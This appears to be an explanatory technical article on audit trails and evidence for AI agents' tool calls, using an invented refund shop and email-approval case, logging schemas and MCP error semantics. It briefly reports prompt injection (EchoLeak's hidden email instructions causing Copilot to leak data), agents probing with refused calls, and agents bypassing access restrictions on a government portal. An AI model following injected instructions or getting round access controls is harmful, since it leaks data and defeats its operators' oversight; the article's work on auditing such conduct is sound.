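# Audit logs and evidence chains for the actions of AI agents

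## What an agent's record is and who relies on it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling software tools, one step after another. It might look up an order, issue a payment and send an email with no person watching. The log of those steps is the agent's record. Companies mostly keep such logs to find bugs, but after a dispute or an accident the log is often the only account of what the agent did. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) contrasts an agent, which nobody can question after its session ends, with a human programmer, whom a colleague can ask about a change later.

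The reader of the record is in an awkward position because the organisation that holds the log usually also runs the agent, and the program that wrote the log normally also carried out the actions.

### How an agent run works

*How tool use works*, part of the AI company Anthropic's developer documentation, describes how a model uses tools without running them itself. An application gives the model a list of tools and the form of input each one accepts. The model replies with a structured request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as an order number. Code outside the model performs the operation and returns the result in the next message, and the model then makes another tool call or finishes. A request is still a tool call even if it is never carried out.

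The program that drives this loop is the harness. Software engineers already used the word for programs that test code or score a model on a benchmark. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) distinguishes the agent harness from these because it acts while the task is under way. Under the paper's definition, an agent harness has four parts: the loop, the interface to the tools, the management of what text the model sees at each step, and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows its instructions.

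The controls matter most for a record because they determine whether a requested call happens. According to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), the harness may validate the arguments, check permissions, apply policy rules or wait for a person's approval before a tool runs. Afterwards, it may clean or summarise the output, so the model may read a different text from the one the tool returned.

Some tools, including web search and code execution, bypass most of this path because Anthropic runs them on its own servers. Several searches can run there before the application receives a reply, and the application's information about what ran comes from that reply.

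### An invented example: the refund agent

An online shop, invented for this example, uses an agent to handle complaints about damaged goods. The agent may read orders, send email and refund up to 200 euros, but a staff member must approve any refund above 100 euros. In one session, the agent works through four complaints and requests twelve tool calls.

| Call | What the model requested | What happened |
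|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read order A | Succeeded |
| 2 | Refund 40 euros on order A | Succeeded |
| 3 | Email customer A | The mail service returned an error |
| 4 | Read an order, with the order number missing | The harness rejected the call as malformed |
| 5 | Read order B | Succeeded |
| 6 | Refund 260 euros on order B | The permission policy refused it as over the limit |
| 7 | Refund 180 euros on order B | The human approver declined |
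| 8 | Email customer B | Succeeded |
| 9 | Read order C | Succeeded |
| 10 | Refund 75 euros on order C | Succeeded |
| 11 | Read order D | Succeeded |
| 12 | Refund 60 euros on order D | Timed out, although the payment service had paid |

The harness recorded seven successful calls, including two refunds totalling 115 euros. The payment service paid out 175 euros. At call 12, the harness timed out waiting for a response, but by then the money was on its way to the customer. A payment that never started and one whose confirmation was lost look the same from inside the harness.

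### Where along the path a record can arise

Kainan and Hershman describe three ways to attach a recorder to a run. It can subscribe to hooks, the points at which a harness signals an event such as a prompt or a tool call. It can read the transcript that many harnesses already keep. Or it can run in a proxy, a program on the network path to the model or the tools, and copy whatever passes through. The company that serves the model, the system that collects human approvals, and the software on which the agent acts may also keep records. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) observes that logs kept by the agent's deployer may be better for understanding how a tool affected the agent's behaviour, while logs kept by the tool's provider may reveal more about the effects of the tool itself.

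Each of these vantage points covers only the calls that reach it. In the shop, nine of the twelve calls reached the order system, the mail service or the payment service, so those systems could hold traces of them. Calls 4, 6 and 7 stopped earlier, so a record of them exists only if the harness wrote them down, or if something recorded the traffic between harness and model or the decisions of the policy and the approver. For call 12, the harness has the request, but only the payment service can show that the money went out.

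In practice the harness's account tends to be the only one. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the sole writer of the record in every one. It also found a gap that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call per reply. When the model sent three at once, the harness refused the reply, asked for a single call, and saved a record containing neither the reply nor the refusal. In one set of 28 SWE-agent runs, 19 records were missing tool calls, either for this reason or because an argument was rejected. Every incomplete SWE-agent record looked orderly and complete. Across five harnesses, the paper's checks found that 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, and nearly all of the 33 were SWE-agent's.

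### Debugging log, audit trail, evidence

Developers use a debugging log to work out why a program misbehaved. If the log drops entries to save space, or changes format with each release, they may be annoyed, but nobody has broken an obligation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* standardises how monitoring software describes an agent's operations as "spans", or timed units of work. This common format makes logs easier to search, but it doesn't require anyone to keep them. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) make a similar point in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* about the tools that track model development, which serve developers well but often omit who approved a change, on what conditions and why.

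The *audit trail* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes a chronological record "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination" of a sequence of events, from inception to results. A trail for call 12 that ends at the timeout falls short of this definition because it does not reach the result. The *audit trail* entry in ATIS's telecommunications industry glossary covers attempted as well as completed accesses, which would include the five unsuccessful calls in the shop's session.

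Ojewale and colleagues add the decisions people made, such as approvals and waivers, and require that changes to the trail be detectable. Their trail covers a model's life from training through release to monitoring. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, want the same for the run itself, including its retries, approvals and handoffs. In their example, an agent tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, changes the content and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. An auditor who has only the final email cannot tell whether it was an ordinary message or a successful workaround. Similarly, in the shop's calls 6 and 7, the policy rejects 260 euros and the model then tries 180.

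A debugging log or an audit trail becomes evidence when someone offers it to settle a question for a reader who was not there and may have reason to doubt the writer. Dai and colleagues call a record "hearsay" if it rests only on its writer's word, and "evidentiary" if an outsider can check it without trusting the writer. Courts are more permissive than the term "hearsay" suggests. In *United States v. Vela* (1982), a federal appeals court confirmed that computerised business records can be admitted under the same general standards as other records of regular activity, so a court may well admit a company's own log. How much a judge should believe that log is a separate question, and the stricter test from Dai and colleagues is useful for answering it.

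Three further terms describe what can go wrong with a record, and people often run them together.

NIST defines *chain of custody* as a process that documents each person who handled the evidence, the date and time of collection or transfer, and the purpose of the transfer. If an engineer at the shop copies the session log to a laptop and a lawyer receives it a week later, the chain consists of the notes on both steps. The chain begins when somebody collects the record, so it can't supply anything the harness failed to log.

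Integrity means that the entries have not changed since the harness or another writer made them. Usage varies. NIST's page for the term *integrity* lists about two dozen definitions from official publications. Most concern unauthorised alteration or destruction, but one reads "complete and unaltered". Including completeness in the definition causes trouble, because a log can pass a technical integrity check even when half of what happened is missing from it.

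A record is complete if it contains every action of the relevant kind. Financial auditors have long tested for completeness separately from whether the recorded transactions took place. *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the US audit regulator PCAOB, lists "completeness" (the transactions that belong in the accounts are there) separately from "existence or occurrence" (the recorded transactions took place). *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies the distinction to agents.

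If the shop's harness wrote nothing about call 4 and nobody touched the other eleven entries, the log has integrity but is incomplete. If all twelve entries are present but someone has since changed 260 to 160 in the sixth, the log is complete but lacks integrity. A complete, unaltered log can still mislead, because the harness may have wrongly recorded call 12 as "refund failed" in the first place.

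### Who reads the record, and what they ask

Incident responders are usually the first to use the record, sometimes while the agent is still running. They need to know what it touched and whether it can still act. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine came after a run of incidents that included the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. It says security teams should be able to establish the agent's identity, what it is permitted to do at that moment, why a specific action was allowed, what the agent had read beforehand, and whether they can stop it and reconstruct events.

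Finding the cause of an incident takes more than a description of what happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep the inputs and outputs of every component, the actions an agent attempted and the errors its tools returned. The paper discusses EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract confidential data. Public advisories described what happened, but they did not contain the email Copilot took in, the intermediate prompts or its outputs. Investigators would need all of these to explain why Copilot followed the instructions.

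Auditors work more slowly and start from a rule or a claim. Nian and colleagues reduce the auditor's task to five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. If the shop states that a person decides on every refund above 100 euros, call 7 is one example that supports the claim. It is harder to rule out a large refund that never reached the approver, because the auditor has to know whether the record is complete.

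A regulator wants to know whether the operator kept the records required by law and whether the system worked as intended. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime. Zhao reports that this duty was postponed and now applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The article does not specify which records would settle a given claim. A shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, so the shop's reasons for keeping a good record are more likely commercial.

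Courts first consider whether a record is authentic. In the United States, the party offering a digital record must produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what the party says it is. A federal appeals court held in *United States v. Bonallo* (1988) that the mere possibility of alteration does not make a record untrustworthy, though opponents commonly object that computer files are easy to alter. An objection is stronger if it points to an undocumented transfer or an entry that conflicts with another system's log.

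People affected by an agent's actions tend to have the narrowest questions and the least access to its records. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank customer who follows a chatbot's mortgage advice and later learns from the underwriters that the product was unsuitable. The explanation depends on which model version and instructions were live that day, and only the bank can look that up. Some affected parties do not learn for months that an agent's actions affected them. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an OpenAI agent got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026 and read non-public files. Services Australia, the agency concerned, received notice on 10 September.

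The shop's customer D may have no complaint, because a bank statement shows that the 60 euro refund arrived. The shop's log, however, lists the refund as timed out. If a member of staff relies on the log and pays again, the shop loses 60 euros.

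## Deciding in advance which questions the record must settle

The shop with the refund agent might tell its customers that a member of staff approves every large refund. Nobody could check that claim, even with excellent records, until the shop specifies what amount counts as large, which months the claim covers, and whose record of an approval counts. The shop has to settle these points before it designs the log, because nobody can later recover a field that the harness never wrote.

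In Zhao's method, a claim about an agent is "auditable" once it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, and the rule for turning those records into a verdict. The claim must also name who writes each record, and whoever checks the claim must be able to obtain the records. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these things. The idea comes from professional assurance, where practitioners check whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable before accepting an engagement. Fixing the claim first also keeps an operator from later changing it to exclude awkward cases.

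### Rewriting one statement

Zhao describes an invented firm whose agent summarises a folder of documents and emails documents to outside recipients. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version of this claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address from 1 to 31 March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7.

P-7 depends on grants, which are permissions issued by the firm's authorization server, a separate program that signs people in and records what they allow. Each email must be covered by a grant that names its recipient and the hash of its attachment, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email is sent. One grant may list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve them together.

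The harness writes the agent record, the authorization server logs the grants, and a mail gateway logs deliveries and computes the attachment hashes itself. Every external email must pass through the gateway. The gateway's log is an independent record, meaning one that the agent and its harness cannot alter.

The new claim is narrower than the original claim because it leaves out emails without attachments. Even if the firm passes the check, it has shown nothing about a plain-text email to a journalist, and a client who relied on the original claim could fairly object.

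The decision rule has three outcomes. The claim is *contradicted* if the records show that even one in-scope email broke the policy. If the breach is something missing, such as a grant, showing it requires that the log that should contain it be complete for the relevant period. The claim is *supported* if the records demonstrably capture every in-scope email and each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

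### The March emails

Zhao takes the claim through five states of evidence, labelled A to E.

In state A the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step but lets the agent email any domain, although the task involves one outside lawyer. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what an auditor can learn from a configuration before a run, from a partial record during it and from the finished record. The configuration shows what the agent could do but contains no emails, so the auditor cannot settle the March claim.

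State B adds the records of one email, tx-19. The agent record includes a grant. The authorization server logged at 10:02:11 that a user called Alvarez had approved that grant for the same recipient and attachment hash, and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later with a matching hash. The records from three separate writers match, so this email met P-7. The auditor cannot settle the March claim until they have matched every other delivery.

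State C settles the claim. On 6 March the agent sent tx-23, with an attachment, to a press address, and the gateway logged the delivery. The agent record contains a confirmation from Alvarez's account in the agent's chat interface, but it names no grant. The server's log is complete for the period in which the server could have issued a grant, and it contains none that covers this email. This contradicts the March claim. Alvarez may well have meant to send the email, but the finding is only that the approval P-7 requires did not exist.

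For tx-31, in state D, the agent record lists no grant and lacks a correlation identifier, a value shared across logs so that their entries can be matched. The firm also lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. A grant may have existed, so an auditor who reported a violation would be treating missing records as evidence of one. The verdict is undecidable, and the lost log is a separate finding against the firm's record-keeping. Zhao's remedy is to log the correlation identifier on every send, but matching the entries would still have required a surviving copy of the server's log.

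In state E the agent record passes every integrity check. It is signed and hash-chained, meaning that each entry includes the hash of the one before it. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account, and no grant matches the fourth. The agent may have sent it by a route the harness does not log, or the harness may have dropped the entry. A person may also have used the account, in which case the claim does not cover the email. The verdict on this email is undecidable, but it probably would not have been if the gateway had recorded which program sent each message.

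Zhao also recommends that the gateway check for a grant before it delivers anything, which would have stopped tx-23.

The three verdicts can reward a firm for keeping worse records. Had the firm lost an hour of the server's log from before tx-23, a grant from that hour might have covered the email, so state C would have been undecidable too and the firm would have avoided a contradiction. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't settle a question, but payment law answers this for payments. Article 72 of the EU's payment services directive, as quoted on a question page of the EBA, the EU's banking authority, requires the provider to prove that a disputed payment was authenticated and accurately recorded. Under the British version of the rule, a record that someone used the card or app does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment. An operator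 under a duty like this should therefore count an "undecidable" verdict as a loss.

### A confirmation on screen and an authorization

State C depends on the difference between clicking "confirm" and approving a grant. The same distinction appears in *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft on agents' identities and permissions from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. According to the draft, confirmations that an agent collects while it works "do not by themselves constitute authorization", and the developer must bind them to a grant from the authorization server. For example, the server can send a request to an authenticator app on the user's phone. The draft is work in progress and lets each deployment choose its own policy, so the rule that every email needs a grant comes from P-7 alone.

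A click in the chat window has two weaknesses as evidence of approval. The harness that sends the email also writes the entry that permits it. The entry may not show what the person approved, because permission to "send the email" covers any recipient and any file. An approval bound to specific arguments covers only one recipient and one attachment hash, so it doesn't cover a changed file.

Payment systems already work this way. The "dynamic linking" article of *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of payment regulation, requires the code that authenticates a payment to be specific to the amount and payee the payer agreed to. For a batch, the code must cover the total and the specific payees. One practical concern, submitted as a question to the European Banking Authority, is that a single batch file may contain thousands of account numbers.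 A separate proposal before the IETF would tie the request that a server authorised to a hash of the request the agent sent.

Neither a click nor a grant shows what the approver understood. Zhao defends batch grants partly because asking a person to confirm every action may lead to automation bias, the habit of accepting whatever the machine suggests.

### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves, under a model with explicit assumptions, that an agent record cannot support such a claim by itself. In this model, the audited party is the agent together with the team that runs it. This party writes its own record and may omit actions, but it never records an action it did not take. Independent writers, such as the gateway and the authorization server, are outside its control and accurately record whatever passes through them. If they log an approval from a signed-in account, the account's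 holder gave it. A decision rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

Suppose the agent record lists two emails, each with a valid grant. In one history, the agent sent only those two. In another, it also sent a third without a grant, which the harness did not record. An auditor who has only the agent record sees the same entries in both cases. "Contradicted" would be wrong in the first history and "supported" would be wrong in the second, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable". This is the "same records" lemma, and each of its three corollaries rests on a similar pair of histories.

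Under the coverage corollary, no sound rule can return "supported" if the agent could have sent an unapproved email without changing any independent record. The gateway's log solves this problem only if every email must pass through the gateway.

The authorization corollary applies when a policy requires a human to approve each action and its arguments. If the independent records lack that approval for an action, or omit the recipient, they are also consistent with a history in which nobody approved it. If only the harness logged an approval, that log entry therefore cannot support the claim that a human approved the action.

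The third corollary is that integrity checks cannot make up for missing coverage. Signatures, hash chains and anchors (copies of the latest hash held by an outsider) all still verify if an email was never logged. Dai and colleagues saw a related failure in practice when they made a harness falsify 28 records and its own hash chain verified on all of them. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) likewise warns that an external anchor does not show that the log is complete.

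Refuting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. If the records show one in-scope email and a complete log of grants has none for it, the claim is false, whatever happened to the other emails. To support the claim, the auditor needs records that would have exposed any violating email, including ones nobody suspects. The operator has to arrange that coverage before March begins, while a critic can wait for one bad email but still needs access to the firm's log of grants.

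Some of the assumptions are easy to break. Dai and colleagues made their harness invent sentences as well as omit them, and staff who share a login break the assumption about accounts. Independence is also relative. In the March case, the firm's identity team and IT department supply the other two logs. Both are separate from the team that runs the agent, but a client in dispute with the firm would see three logs with one owner. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes an audit built on self-reported logs as "a narrative, not evidence" and proposes grading an audit's independence along three lines, one of which is the evidence.

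Zhao applies the method to six common claims. One concerns benchmark scores, and the other five concern the agent's conduct or its records.

| Claim as stated | What could settle it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | Identifiers of the model, tool definitions and controls in the run's record, matched to the versions in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the system's controls |
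| "Every external action is logged." | The agent record compared in both directions with an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded path |
| "A person approves every external transmission." | A user-approved grant that covers each action and its arguments and was valid at the time | What the approver understood, and who is legally responsible |
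| "The agent follows policy P." | The policy version in force, tested against the records for the two claims above | Rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." | Signatures and hash chain checked against an outsider's copy, and completeness tested against another writer's record | That the log is tamper-proof, and events that no second record covers |

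### From the claim to the fields

Zhao's method extends the earlier framework of Nian and colleagues, which judges one action at a time. Their central result is that if a policy depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, nobody can decide from the record whether the agent complied, however many events the log holds. If the shop's harness logged all twelve calls but omitted the refund amounts, nobody could tell from the log whether any of the refunds complied with the rule about refunds above 100 euros.

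The framework turns an auditor's five questions into five dimensions with measures attached:

- Action recoverability is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and the share of the necessary fields that survive for each.
- Lifecycle coverage is the share of a run's phases, including retries and approvals, that the record shows.
- Policy checkability is the share of policies that the record can decide either way.
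- Responsibility attribution is the share of actions that an auditor can trace from the component that acted back to whoever started the chain.
- Evidence integrity is a grade that rises from no protection to signed entries.

Nian and colleagues count a run as auditable if every dimension clears a threshold set for the deployment, but they give no guidance on where to set the thresholds. Their evidence comes from their own tools, and they did not complete a full audit of any one system. In one of their measurements, a gate that checked and recorded each tool call before it ran added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which answers a common objection about overhead. They also propose an "Auditability Card", a form on which a developer discloses what the system offers on each dimension and what happens if logs go missing.

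### What the method leaves undecided

Both frameworks handle structural rules, such as "this tool needs prior approval", which a program can check from recorded fields. A rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer instead depends on what the text means. In *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) encountered the same division in US health privacy law. Their algorithm reads an incomplete log, marks each condition true, false or unknown, and returns whatever is unresolved, to be settled when more information arrives or a person decides. They estimated that it could settle every condition automatically in 17 of the 84 clauses on transmitting health information, and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. Other conditions depend on matters such as whether a hospital believed a death was suspicious. An operator with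 such rules should keep what a person will need to judge them, which for an email means its full text.

Auditors can partly check rules about purpose from a log. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) describes an algorithm that compares logged behaviour with what a given purpose would allow. If the behaviour doesn't fit treatment, the auditor can conclude that someone broke a rule such as "only for treatment". Behaviour that doesn't fit marketing shows compliance with a rule such as "never for marketing".

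The method has not been tested. Zhao constructed the March records for teaching, without running an agent. The paper outlines a test in which researchers would plant known violations, delete selected fields and records, and count correct verdicts and false contradictions. Until someone runs this test, nobody knows how often two auditors with the same worksheet would agree.

When a claim is precise, everyone inside the firm also knows which entry an auditor will look for. Brandes (*Record Sufficiency*, 2026) distinguishes a record's form from its truth and notes that a false record passes every mechanical check. He cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues adjusting or falsifying records kept for accountability. The risk of falsification is another reason to have someone else write the record that settles the claim.

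### Choosing the claims and the writers

An operator can do this work in an afternoon for a small agent. The steps below use the refund shop.

1. Collect the sentences that outsiders may hold the shop to, such as promises to customers and contract terms, and start with those that would cost most if they proved false.
2. Rewrite each one with a policy version, a period and a unit of counting. "A member of staff approves every refund above 100 euros" has a loophole: after the approver declined 180 euros on order B, the agent could have paid 90 euros twice. The shop must decide whether the limit applies to a refund or to an order.
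3. For every condition in the policy, name the record that would show it and the component that writes that record. If only the harness writes it, route the action through something the harness does not control. The payment service already lists payouts, but the approval tool should write its own entry with the order, the amount and the approver.
4. Write the decision rule, including the missing records that would make the claim undecidable, and agree it with the likely reader before anyone opens the logs. Check that this reader can actually obtain the records.
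5. Try the rule on an old session. In the earlier example the payment service paid out 40, 75 and 60 euros. If the agent has no other way to pay, that list alone supports the claim for the session, because no refund exceeded 100 euros and none needed approval.
6. Note beside the claim what a full set of records would still leave open, such as whether the approver looked at the photographs of the damage, and publish no wording broader than the claim.

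## What to write down for each call, including calls that fail

If the shop logs only completed actions, its record will have gaps. The session of twelve calls would produce seven accurate rows, for four order lookups, two refunds and an email. They would not show that the email to customer A failed, that the agent asked for 260 euros and then 180 on order B, or that customer D received 60 euros.

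### Why failures matter as evidence

A run of refused or malformed calls can show that an agent is probing for one that works, perhaps because an email it read contained hidden instructions. If it finds one, that call may look ordinary, and only the earlier failures show how the agent found it.

Refusals also show that a control works. Call 6, where the policy stopped a refund, helps an auditor check whether the shop enforces its 200 euro limit. A log without refusals would look the same if the policy check had never run. Repeated attempts show how the agent reacted to a refusal. Two refunds of 90 euros on order B would look harmless if the log left out the failed attempts at 260 and 180 euros. Failed calls also explain double payments. If the agent had repeated call 12 after the timeout, customer D would have received 120 euros, but a log of only successful calls would show a single refund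 of 60 euros.

Harnesses can lose this evidence without any tampering, as SWE-agent did on 19 of 28 runs in the study by Dai and colleagues, because it was designed to treat a reply it refused as if it had never arrived. If it had logged attempted calls instead of only accepted ones, a reply with three tool calls would have left three entries marked as rejected, along with the harness's request for a single call.

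A careful reader can't make up for such a gap. In a separate test, Dai and colleagues made another harness leave a model reply out of 14 records, then asked two AI models whether each record was faithful. One model labeled 7 of the 14 unfaithful, along with 5 of 13 faithful ones. The other labeled 8 of the 14 unfaithful, along with 11 of 14 faithful ones.

### The fields and the reason for each

The schema below covers every attempted call. A small organization could drop some of the detail, but each field records information that the others don't.

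| Field | What to write | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | One value for the whole session | Groups the calls made for one task |
| Call identifier | A value the harness never reuses | Ties the outcome to the request |
| Sequence number | A count that rises by one with each entry | A jump from 11 to 13 reveals a lost entry |
| Writer | The component that produced the entry | A reader can weigh the harness's word separately from the approval tool's |
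| Agent | Its authenticated identity and the configuration in force | The same agent may behave differently after an update |
| User | The person or account the agent acted for | Separates the agent's own permissions from borrowed ones |
| Tool and version | Server address, tool name and a hash of the tool's definition | Two servers may offer tools with the same name |
| Effect-setting arguments | Amount, payee, recipient, file hash | Most policies depend on them |
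| Authorization | The rule and its version, the decision, any grant | Shows why the harness let the call through |
| Approver | The account, and the arguments on the approver's screen | Shows what the person agreed to |
| Times | Request, start and end, with the time zone | Shows whether approval came before execution |
| Outcome | One of the categories below, and whether anything outside changed | A timeout and a refusal have different consequences |
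| Result | The returned text or its hash, with any error message | Lets a reader check a copy of the reply |
| What the model had read | References to the texts it received before the call | Helps to explain why it made the request |
| Earlier attempt | The call that this one repeats | Exposes retries and double execution |

Zhao uses the term "effect-setting arguments" for the values that determine what a call does, such as an email's recipient. Zhao's sample entries record the recipient in full and the attachment as a hash, so a reader can compare both with the mail gateway's log. The entries have no outcome field, so the reader also needs that log to learn whether the email went out.

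The harness needs its own call identifiers, even when the tool software already attaches one to each request. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, with more than 400 million monthly downloads of its software kits according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). In MCP, a client inside the harness sends requests to a server that offers the tools. Each request has an identifier, but the base specification only requires it to differ from those of the client's other open requests, so the client may reuse it once a reply arrives.

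Clients and servers report their own names under MCP, and the protocol does not verify them, so the agent field should hold the identity that the agent proved when it signed in. Tool names are unique only within one server, and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) warns against using the server's name to distinguish two tools called "search". Tool definitions have no version field, but a hash of the definition can serve as one because it changes whenever the description or expected inputs change.

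The field for what the model had read takes the most work to fill. If the harness changed a tool's output before passing it to the model, the log needs a reference to both versions. If the model requested a second refund after call 12, an investigator would want to know whether the harness had sent it "refund failed" or "no reply, the payment may have gone through", since the first message makes a second refund reasonable.

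### Writing the intent first and the outcome afterwards

The harness should write two entries for each call, because if it writes one only when the call finishes, a crash in the middle of a payment leaves no trace of the payment. The first entry, the intent, records the request and the result of the automatic checks. The harness executes the call only after the log has stored this entry, and it writes the second entry, the outcome, when the call ends. An investigator can find the calls to look into by searching for intents with no outcome.

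Sharif (2026) adds a second reason in *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposed logging format: an entry written after the event can't show that a check took place beforehand. The format's first version didn't specify when the harness had to write an entry. The current version requires the harness to log a refusal, or a referral to a person, before execution. For systems that are high-risk under the EU AI Act, every action that changes something outside the system, moves money or delegates work to another agent needs one entry beforehand and another afterwards.

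In the shop's session, the nine calls that reached a tool get two entries each. Calls 4 and 6 end at the automatic checks, so each needs only one. Call 7 gets one entry when the harness asks the approver and another when the approver declines, which brings the total to 22. An approved refund would need three entries, because the approval also has to be in the log before the money moves.

These are the two entries for call 12, with invented values:

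```json
{"seq": 21, "phase": "intent", "writer": "harness",
 "run": "r-4471", "call": "r-4471-12", "repeats": null,
 "time": "2026-11-03T14:20:05.120Z",
 "agent": "refund-agent", "config": "cfg-88", "user": "complaints-desk",
 "tool": "payments.shop.example/refund", "tool_definition": "b81f...",
 "args": {"order": "D", "amount_cents": 6000, "currency": "EUR",
          "idempotency_key": "r-4471-12"},
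 "authorization": {"rule": "refunds-v3", "decision": "allowed"},
 "approver": null, "model_had_read": ["seq 20", "complaint-D"]}

{"seq": 22, "phase": "outcome", "writer": "harness",
 "run": "r-4471", "call": "r-4471-12",
 "time": "2026-11-03T14:20:35.124Z",
 "outcome": "timed_out", "effect": "unknown",
 "error": "no reply within 30 seconds", "result": null,
 "told_model": "No reply. The refund may have gone through."}
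```

The idempotency key lets the payment service recognise a repeated request. If the harness sends the refund again with the same key, a service that supports such keys returns the first result instead of paying twice.

This entry closes call 7:

```json
{"seq": 12, "phase": "outcome", "writer": "approval-tool",
 "run": "r-4471", "call": "r-4471-07",
 "time": "2026-11-03T14:11:48.902Z",
 "outcome": "declined_by_person", "effect": "none",
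 "approver": "staff-17",
 "approver_saw": {"order": "B", "amount_cents": 18000, "currency": "EUR"},
 "told_model": "A member of staff declined this refund."}
```

The label "intent" is only the writer's claim that an entry was written before the call ran. One sample entry in Sharif's draft has this label but includes the call's duration, 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known beforehand. This is probably a mistake in the example, but a real log could contain the same contradiction. A reader can check the order by comparing the intent entry's timestamp with when the payment service received the request, if the two clocks agree closely enough.

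Sharif's format also uses "success" in two senses. In an entry written before the call, it means the harness authorised the call, and in an entry written afterwards, it means the call completed. Someone who filters the log for "success" will count authorised payments as completed. Separate fields for the decision and the outcome, as in the samples above, prevent this mistake.

### The outcomes to keep apart

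A call is **rejected as malformed** when the harness or the tool cannot process the request, as with the missing order number in call 4. Such a call has no external effect. The entry should contain the request exactly as the model wrote it, because a cleaned-up version would hide the fault.

When a policy rule blocks a well-formed request, the log entry needs to include the rule and its version, because a limit of 200 euros in November may have been 300 in October.

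**Declined by a person.** Someone reviewed the request and refused it. Logs often record this the same way as a policy refusal, but only a human decision counts towards the shop's claim about large refunds. If the approver never answers, the entry should record an expired request, since nobody decided anything.

When a tool returns an error, the log should include the full error message, because the call may still have had an effect. For example, a tool that issues a refund and then fails to update the order may report an error even though the money has already been sent.

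**Timed out with unknown effect** means that the harness stopped waiting before it learned whether the call had worked. The harness should record the effect as unknown, even if most timeouts are harmless. When the shop later checks with the payment service and finds the 60 euros, the harness adds a new entry with the payment reference and leaves entry 22 unchanged. A reader can then see both what the agent believed at the time and what the shop learned later.

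**Succeeded.** The tool reported success. For an email, this may only mean that the mail service accepted the message for delivery.

A retry needs its own field because it is a relation between two calls, and the second attempt also ends in one of the ways above. The model may retry with new arguments, as it did between calls 6 and 7, or the harness may repeat a request automatically. A network library underneath the harness may also resend a request without reporting it to the harness, so developers should either switch this off for payments or make the library report every attempt.

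### How MCP and OpenTelemetry represent errors

MCP divides failures into two groups. A protocol error means the tool is unknown, the request is malformed or the server has failed, and it arrives as a numbered error. A tool execution error covers a failed service, invalid input or a broken business rule, and it arrives as an ordinary result with the isError flag set to true. This result still has the type "complete", so a logger that checks only the type will record a failed refund as finished.

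Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors* moved invalid arguments from protocol errors to tool execution errors so that the model could read the message and correct its request. This helps agents recover, but a mistyped date and a failed payment now carry the same flag, and only the free text distinguishes them. The protocol's developer documentation page *Errors* describes a protocol error as one "the model never sees", but the specification allows clients to pass these errors to the model. The log therefore has to record whether the harness did so.

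Refusals have no category of their own. The *Tools* page recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but a client that receives a denial sends nothing to the server. A recorder that copies MCP traffic would therefore miss calls 6 and 7.

The protocol's rules also make call 12 possible. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) describes how the protocol sends requests over a network. If the client stops waiting and closes the reply stream, the server must treat this as a cancellation. It should stop work as soon as practical and must not send any further messages about the request. By then the server may already have passed the refund to the payment service, and it is not allowed to tell the client.

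Earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol let a client reconnect to a broken stream and collect the messages it had missed. The protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of this feature in July 2026. A broken stream now loses the request, and the client has to send it again as a new request with a new identifier. Resending an order lookup is harmless, but resending a refund risks a second payment unless both requests carry the same idempotency key.

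A tool can also pause a call to ask for more information, such as a user name. The client then repeats the request with the answer and a new request identifier. The harness should log both requests under one call identifier, or a single action will look like two.

The harness should also store the error message and the library version with each error number, because the number alone can be ambiguous. The MCP specification assigns no code to a timeout that arises inside the client. For one version of a third-party library, docs.rs' *McpErrorCode* page lists −32001 as a timeout. For another version, docs.rs lists the same number as a mismatch between a request's header and its body. The July 2026 revision of MCP assigns −32020 to that mismatch.

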